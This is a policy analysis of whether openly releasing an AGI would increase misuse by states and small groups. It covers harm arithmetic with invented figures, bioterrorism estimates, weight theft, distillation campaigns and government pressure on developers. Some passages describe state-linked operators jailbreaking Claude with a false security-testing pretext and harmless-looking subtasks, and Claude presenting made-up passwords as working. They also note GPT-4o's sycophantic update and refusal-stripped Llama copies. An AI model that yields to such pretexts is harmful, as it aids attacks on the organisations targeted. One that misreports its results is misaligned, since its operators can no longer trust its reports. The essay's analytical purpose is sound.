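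Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that norms from software security carry over to AI because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can remove that useful habit. A detector might help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news for research, found that articles that had got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many such articles.

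They also noted that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose own AI researchers would probably have made the same discovery without the publication. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the benefits that openness brings to science and the economy.

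Their doubts apply less to hacking, where an ordinary patch can fix a flaw that an AI discovers. But people could use a published AGI to keep finding flaws, and no single patch could fix them all.

### A formula and a worked case

One can turn these ideas into arithmetic by estimating, for each class of actor:

expected harm = attempts × chance of access × chance of success × harm

Attempts are the number of times a year that members of the class try to do serious harm with an AGI. Access is the chance that they can use one without effective safeguards. Success is the chance that an attempt works if they have that access. Harm is the average damage from a successful attempt, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in the table are invented.

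| Class of actor | Attempts | Access, closed then open | Success | Harm | Expected harm, closed | Expected harm, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | 2 | 0.95, then 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Other states | 5 | 0.3, then 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| Small groups | 200 | 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.01 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | | | | | 117 | 170 |

Release raises expected harm by 53 units, or 45%. States other than the leading ones account for 36 of those units. Small groups account for only 12, although they make 200 of the 207 attempts. Leading states do most of the damage with or without release, which hardly changes what they can get. Release would leave expected harm unchanged only if it also helped defenders cut successful attacks by about 31%.

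Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Change to the invented case | Closed | Open | Cut in successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 170 | 31% |
| Leading states' access to a closed AGI is 0.5 | 72 | 170 | 58% |
| Other states' access to a closed AGI is 0.6 | 135 | 170 | 21% |
| A small group's success does 100 units of harm | 153 | 314 | 51% |
| Small groups make twice as many attempts after release | 117 | 186 | 37% |
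| Small groups' access after release is only 0.4 | 117 | 162 | 28% |
| Leading states make one attempt after release, not two | 117 | 120 | 2.5% |

The result depends heavily on assumptions about the leading states. Release would look far worse if a closed developer could keep its AGI from them half the time. If release made these states attack half as often, because their rivals had the same AGI, it would do almost no net harm. Supporters of openness hope for roughly this second outcome, but the formula cannot be used to test whether it would happen.

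The 31% figure also depends on defenders becoming better at stopping everyone, including the leading states. If they make no progress against the leading states, they must prevent 53 of the 70 units that the other actors would cause, or 76%.

Small groups' access to open models is hard to estimate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill. But they add that once someone has stripped the safeguards from a copy, many others can use it. The framework comes from the research group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models. It nevertheless recommends a lower threshold of ability for raising concern in tests before an open release, because the developer cannot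 add protection afterwards.

The formula counts no harm from people without an AGI, although some would attack with other tools. A marginal estimate would subtract the damage they could do that way. Counting attempts also doesn't suit a government that reads its citizens' messages every day. One could treat each year of surveillance as an attempt that almost always succeeds, but would still have to decide how much harm each year does.

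Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the expected deaths from individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to start an epidemic. He excluded states. He multiplied the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would not be stopped, and would try. He then multiplied the result by the chance of an epidemic and the likely deaths.

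In his main scenario, an AI coaches people through planning an attack and doing the laboratory work. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thought less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

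Righetti's estimate of the chance with the AI is very uncertain. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without the AI. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. These figures estimate the effect of an AI's abilities if nobody adds further safeguards. That resembles an open release, but Righetti did not compare open with closed models.

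### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In the invented case, a few states do far more harm than hundreds of small groups. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked when this would be true of biological attacks. In their risk-chain model, an attacker must pass a series of steps between intending an attack and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

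As an invented example, suppose each of 10,000 weak actors has a 30% chance of passing any given step, and each of ten strong actors has a 90% chance. If misuse requires passing eight steps, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.3⁸, or about 0.7, for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3, for the strong. If a new tool removes two of the steps, the figures become about 7.3 and 5.3. The weak actors now have more expected successes than the strong, although the remaining six steps are as hard as before.

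The full model behaves in the same way. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a powerful actor is the more likely culprit if an attack occurs, but weaker actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors and ten strong ones, and only one in 10,000 of the weak and half of the strong can complete a particular step. Even if an AGI got everyone through all the other steps, we would expect one weak actor and five strong ones to succeed.

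Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes that testing how a man-made germ spreads is such a step. He argues that to cause a global catastrophe, the germ must be new to its defenders and able to spread, and that nobody can calculate its spread from its design because spread depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets. Its makers would therefore need large and costly tests. He thinks AI cannot remove this obstacle, since even a superintelligence would lack the data. If he is right, only a well-resourced group that meant to do harm could succeed.

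Montague says Sandberg and Nelson believe that numerous weak actors pose most of the danger, but in their abstract they claim this only for attacks with few steps. His own argument is also narrower than it looks, because someone who copies a known virus does not have to discover whether it spreads. He answers that defenders would recognise a known disease such as smallpox and already have vaccines for it. That might prevent a global catastrophe but not the epidemics in Righetti's estimate, which kill 2.5 million people in his central case.

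Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since written that the focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). If they are right, any estimate of how a release affects misuse is based on less research for states than for individuals.

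### From present models to AGI

Estimates for current models take into account what people could use instead, such as web search, an older program or another company's model. Alexander puts the best open models only about six months behind the closed ones. Comparison with existing tools makes many of today's releases look fairly harmless, but it would count heavily against releasing the first open AGI, because people would have no equal to it that they could run without supervision. That might remain true only for months if rivals were close behind, but a single serious attack could take less time than that.

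An AGI could also bring unskilled attackers into Shevlane and Dafoe's middle group by supplying the technical skill they lack. It might equally help defend a small hospital that cannot afford a security team. The chance that an attack succeeds could therefore rise or fall, and measurements of weaker models do not show which.

The worst cases would probably get worse as well. Alexander points out that the median non-state bioterrorist incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. But those attackers had no AGI to help them, and a median of zero doesn't rule out rare disasters. In the invented case, a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that does a million units of harm would add 100 units to the expected harm, nearly as much as the total for a closed model. No test of a current model could show whether that chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

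*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers struggle to track where present open models spread and what people do with them. Developers cannot monitor private copies, so a lack of known misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. CSET limited its comparison of open and closed models to current ones because judgements about future models are more speculative. It added that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening later ones.

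A mistaken estimate also does more harm when nobody can withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. In the invented case, 53 extra units of misuse a year would add up to 530 over ten years, unless better defences or newer models reduced the total.

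A developer that is unsure of its estimate has a reason to wait and learn more, because it can still publish a closed AGI later. But while it waits, any state that had stolen the weights or built an equal system could use its AGI against defenders outside the company, who would not have their own copies.

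## Do foreign states need an open release?

How much an open release would help a foreign state depends on what that state could get without one. It could build a powerful system itself, steal the weights of someone else's, distil a rival's model, or use a hosted service under a false identity. These routes differ greatly in cost and in how many states could use them. The third column of the table gives judgements based on the evidence below.

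| Route | What it costs today | States that can probably manage it | What the original developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a system | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, with chips and skilled staff | The United States and China, and a few others at a lower level | Nothing |
| Steal the weights | A spying operation, then servers to run the model | States with strong intelligence services | Guard the weights, but do nothing after the theft |
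| Distil a rival's model | Perhaps a few million dollars for the answers, plus a model to train on them | States with capable AI companies | Ban accounts and alter answers |
| Use a hosted service under cover | Subscriptions and false accounts | Almost any | Watch, refuse, ban |
| Download an open model | Nothing for the weights, but the same servers | Almost any that can buy or rent the chips | Nothing |

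### Building a system

Two models that are now old, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, cost about $78 million and nearly $200 million to train, according to estimates cited by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, raised $2 billion in May 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026). That money also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and serving customers, so it is probably a better guide to what a state would have to spend than the price of one training run.

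A state with money still needs chips. The United States restricts sales of the best ones to China, but some get through. PC Watch's *好調の中国AI「Kimi K3」に米政府が待った、Fable蒸留の疑い* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed in July 2026 that Moonshot had obtained restricted NVIDIA servers and had also used some in Thailand.

A state can build its own system for less if it is willing to lag behind the leading developers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a $200 million training run would cost $25 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

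The latecomer still has to learn the methods, which are harder for developers to guard than weights. Methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an engineer can reveal one in conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could obtain methods through people. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

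For now, only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier of AI development. An open release of an AGI would not give either country its first powerful system, though it might save the trailing country several months of work.

### Stealing the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at the leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer. They include exploiting outdated software, bribing an employee and, at the extreme, sending in soldiers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device.

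RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines a security level (SL) to stop each one. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 a leading state that has made the developer a priority target. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing defences might take about five years to develop.

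The most recent public assessments put the laboratories well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, judges the leading companies' security to be roughly equivalent to SL3, enough to disrupt a criminal gang but not a state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, and the speaker said that the laboratories do not publish their levels. But Anthropic has also said that its own standard did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

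According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day of its limited launch. Using the model falls far short of stealing its weights, but spies also exploit contractors.

States spend heavily on cyber operations. RAND cites a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020, an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. More states can therefore steal a frontier model than can train one. North Korea, for example, could not train one, but on those figures it might well steal one.

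Foreign states can also try repeatedly to steal a model. If each independent operation had only a 5% chance of success, a state that mounted twenty would have a 64% chance that at least one worked. A model's size gives some protection, because copying terabytes is slow and conspicuous. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but about two weeks if the developer capped the outgoing line at ten megabits per second. RAND recommends working on limits like this.

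RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a known theft by a state. A state that stole a model would keep quiet, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded.

### Distilling a rival's model

A developer can distill a stronger model by collecting a great many of its answers, without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

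Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access from resellers instead. By its account, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to steer conversations away from those topics.

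In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, claiming in a letter seen by Reuters that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not look odd for a working programmer. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens at $50 per million, the price Fortune gives for Anthropic's Fable model, the answers would have cost about $1.4 million. Even answers ten times as long would have cost far less than Moonshot raised in May.

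#### What outsiders can confirm

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic wrote that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already favoured.

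None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges lacked any actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the very short interval between American models and Chinese ones, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

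The short interval is a weaker defence than it looks, because developers can use another model's answers late in training, after the long and expensive part is over. Anthropic claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. The ministry's argument about American practice is stronger. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts.

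Others in the US have supported Anthropic's account. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April that OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in a February memo to the committee. Microsoft's researchers had already noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security. In July, Kratsios announced that the US government had information indicating that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, Baptista reports.

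The most detailed official accusation came in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by America's signals intelligence, cyber-defence and federal police agencies, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them, which would make the advisory less independent of Anthropic's claims than it appears.

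Some of the advisory's dates can't be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that China's foreign ministry replied to the advisory by saying the country's AI came from self-reliance. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the commerce ministry calling distillation a common and neutral practice. The two replies are compatible only if distillation contributed little to China's AI.

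The closest thing to independent confirmation is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. It shows that Chinese researchers openly use American models to make training data. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material for smaller Qwen models. But these papers don't confirm that the 24,000 accounts existed, or that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax controlled them.

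People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have closed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this and cited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities. Kratsios argued in an April memo quoted by Axios that companies relying on distillation would be in a weak position as detection improved.

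#### Which states this route suits

All the accused are companies, and a government that wanted to copy them would need similar companies to run the accounts, select the answers and train a model on them. It would also need a model to train, which an open release can provide. The Shanghai team started from an open-weight model, so a state without a frontier industry could do the same with a small staff.

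A company that built an AGI could prevent distillation by keeping it entirely secret, because foreign companies would then have no answers to train on. They would probably get those answers if the company sold the AGI to the public as a hosted service.

### Using a hosted service under cover

A state that only wants a task done does not need its own copy of the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations worldwide. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. The group broke into a few of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as presenting made-up passwords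 as working ones.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report included no technical traces, so outside researchers could not test that judgement. The report also could not show how much Claude added. A state-sponsored group has its own tools and skilled staff, and might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, perhaps more slowly.

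Weaker AI powers have also used hosted models. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing accounts that they linked to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups mostly wanted help with research, translation and simple programming. The two companies made the attributions themselves and could count only the groups they had caught.

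A determined state can usually get access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its strongest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A developer that can't tell which of its customers are foreign will have even more trouble telling which are spies.

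But the developer can then monitor what the state does. Anthropic detected GTG-1002, closed its accounts and warned the organisations it had attacked, and the group's methods became public. If the group had run a private copy of an open model, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect. For a state planning something serious, such as an attack on a power grid, the risk of exposure may matter more than the price of servers.

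### Downloading an open model

A state that downloads a model pays only for the machines to run it. A single server for Kimi K3 costs several hundred thousand dollars, but *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone) quotes an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of the NVIDIA machines that run it well. A defence ministry could easily afford that, although it would be a large expense for a small company.

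Anyone who downloads the best open-weight model gets something close to the best closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found it to be the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. It did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

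Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that developers have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nobody can tell from the download counts how many of the users are governments. Outsiders learn about state use from published papers, purchasing notices and operators' mistakes.

#### ChatBIT and DeepSeek in the Chinese military

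In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted Llama to answer military questions, aiming to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs about 26 gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of one high-end chip.

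The attribution is unusually firm, because the researchers described the work in their own paper. But the paper does not show that any military unit used ChatBIT. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, and that one outdated version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing so much in its own AI. A licence could do little to stop an army from using the model, but Meta's second point has held up well.

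By 2025 the Chinese military had good domestic models to choose from. That October, Reuters published a review of hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records. Reuters had seen a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it advertised as running on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

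Tenders and patents show what an army wants, but not that the products exist or work, and Reuters could not confirm that all of them had been built. They also don't show that the military needed DeepSeek to publish its weights. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government could probably have obtained a private copy by asking.

#### CopyCop's own servers

The Russian-linked network CopyCop is a clearer example of what a state's helpers get from an open model. It runs hundreds of fake news sites aimed at readers in the United States, France, Germany and elsewhere. In 2024 it used OpenAI's hosted models to rewrite articles, and it sometimes left traces of its instructions in the published text. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop had moved to models on its own servers. These were versions of Llama 3 with the refusals removed.

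Recorded Future judged that John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow, very likely runs CopyCop with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. The private company inferred this from websites, infrastructure and other evidence. Its findings don't establish how closely Russian officials direct the work, or whether the new models' articles persuaded anyone. The sites were already publishing machine-written articles before the switch, so the new models probably improved CopyCop's capabilities only modestly. The switch did free CopyCop from an American company that could read its requests and close its accounts.

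Russia has some of the world's best hackers, yet this network used a free model. This may be because an intelligence service that stole a leading model would probably share it with few people, since each new user raises the chance of exposure. It might not give the weights to a propaganda contractor, a provincial police force or a university laboratory, all of which could get openly released weights. So even a state that can steal weights may misuse AI more after an open release, because more of its agencies and contractors would have the model.

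### Would rivals steal it anyway?

In a July 2024 letter defending the release of Llama, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing models would not keep them from America's adversaries. He wrote that these adversaries are great at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to stop them from stealing one. He expected that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would go without. Meta had commercial reasons to defend giving its models away, but the argument deserves an answer.

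The evidence mostly supports him on whether states could steal the weights. In 2024, RAND thought that the most capable states could not be kept out, and this year's estimates still put the leading laboratories around SL3. Kimi K3 would fit on a 2-terabyte thumb drive, though a thief would have to get the drive to the machine where the weights are.

But Zuckerberg's conclusion follows only if theft is quick and common, not just possible. The accusations about distillation, if true, are some evidence that it isn't. Chinese companies are unlikely to have run tens of thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers if they already had its weights. Chinese intelligence may have the weights and refuse to share them, but then theft has spread the model much less widely than publication would.

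"Adversaries" also covers very different states. Leading intelligence services might steal an AGI within months, but most governments have no such service. Even when a state could steal the AGI, keeping it closed delays that state's access, and defenders could use the time to repair the flaws an AGI finds. So Zuckerberg's argument is strong against a developer who claims that secrecy will keep an AGI from China for good, but much weaker as a reason to give the AGI to every other state at once.

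### Is the secret model the dangerous one?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, most fears that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. In a July 2026 statement answering critics who accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models, he wrote that whether such a government publishes its models is "irrelevant", since the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

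China has little need for an open release, because its own companies can build models near the frontier and its government doesn't need anyone's permission to use them. Beijing has so far had little reason to hide its companies' work, and The Wire China reports that, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged people to encourage open source. The documented military projects all use models that anyone can download, but this doesn't rule out secret models, which would not appear in public tenders.

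Amodei's statement also contains a reason to doubt that a secret Chinese model would be far ahead. He holds that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can only bring it within a few months of the leading models. If he is right, a secret model would mainly be a danger later, when China has more chips or the chip controls fail.

His argument is about models that China builds, so it doesn't apply to an American developer deciding whether to publish an AGI. If that developer were six months ahead of China, publishing would erase that lead. China could then improve the model in secret, and the result might be the most dangerous model of all.

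Amodei also wrote that his concern was about authoritarian governments in general. Most of those can't train a frontier model in secret, so it matters very much to them whether somebody publishes one. His argument therefore works best for the strongest authoritarian state and hardly at all for the weaker ones.

### States that can neither build nor steal

The remaining states, which have neither a frontier AI industry nor a first-rate intelligence service, have in principle the most to gain from an open AGI. The state in the earlier example, which wanted an AGI to do the engineering for a missile programme, could not train one or reliably steal one. It might buy access covertly, but missile engineering takes years, so a developer that monitors its service would have a long time to notice. With its own copy of an open AGI, the state could do the work without a developer watching.

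There is little direct evidence that such states are the main beneficiaries today. The documented cases come overwhelmingly from China and Russia, though Iran and North Korea also appear in reports from hosted services. Western companies and journalists look hardest at those four countries, and Chinese institutions also publish papers and tenders that outsiders can read. If a smaller government ran an open model in its interior ministry, nobody outside might ever notice. The lack of cases could therefore mean that these states have gained little, or only that nobody has looked.

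Other shortages may hold foreign states back. A sanctioned state may struggle to buy the servers it needs, and foreign companies can refuse to rent them to it. It may have few engineers who can keep a large model running, although an AGI could help with that. To build and test a missile, it would still need steel, fuel and test ranges, however good the engineering advice.

In the previous section's invented example, states that don't lead in AI had a 0.3 chance of using a closed AGI without effective safeguards, or 0.6 in a variant. The higher figure may be reasonable for Russia or North Korea. For a state with neither hackers nor AI companies, even 0.3 looks too high, because the use of a hosted service is supervised. The fewer routes a state has now, the more of its access would come from an open release.

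## Does closed development stop governments abusing AGI?

A developer that keeps its AGI closed can ban a foreign spy once it identifies one. It will find it much harder to refuse the government whose laws it must obey, or one that is a large customer. Such a government may want an AGI for things most people would accept, like fixing flaws in its own computers, and also for abuses like identifying the organisers of protests.

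### How a developer can refuse, and how a state can respond

The developer has four main ways to refuse, and a determined government has an answer to each.

| What the developer can do | What it relies on | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some uses in a usage policy or contract | Learning of a breach, and a court that will enforce the terms | Insist on a contract without the ban, or keep the use secret |
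| Monitor use and block harmful requests | Seeing the requests | Run the model on a classified network |
| Train the model to refuse | Refusals that hold, in a model nobody has altered | Demand a version without them, or buy another model |
| Cut off the service | The model running on computers the developer controls | Keep its own copy, order the company to continue, or change supplier |

A government can also threaten the rest of the company's business. If it tells its contractors to stop dealing with a developer that refuses to cooperate, the developer can lose far more than one contract. Two recent disputes show how this works, though neither involved an AGI.

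### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (Reuters, in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The Guardian's sources said the agency used it to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibited this, and it hired a law firm to investigate.

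On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Smith said that, because of Microsoft's privacy commitments, the investigators did not look at the customer's files. They used Microsoft's business records, which supported parts of the report under review, including the customer's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

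Microsoft's refusal probably changed where Unit 8200 kept its data more than what the unit could do. In a follow-up article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft acted 50 days after that first article. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so it is unclear whether Amazon took the data or whether the unit lost any useful AI services in the meantime.

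Microsoft hosted the service and could switch it off, but it needed journalists to discover the problem. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A closed AGI developer that promised its government customers the same privacy would have the same difficulty detecting misuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft refused a foreign military. Anthropic refused its own country's defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

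American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. She found that the two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic would have had to train a new one, which the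 department would test before using.

Claude Gov was a closed model, but once the department had deployed it, Anthropic had little more technical control over it than Moonshot has over a copy of Kimi K3 that someone else has downloaded. The main difference was that the department had signed a contract and wanted Anthropic's future models.

#### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the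 law, a promise to use an AGI only lawfully would leave citizens open to surveillance that no legislature had considered.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

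Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller company, or one that depended on government work, might have given in.

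#### The court rulings

Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misused a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. But she did not make the department buy Claude, and both sides agreed that it could choose its own supplier.

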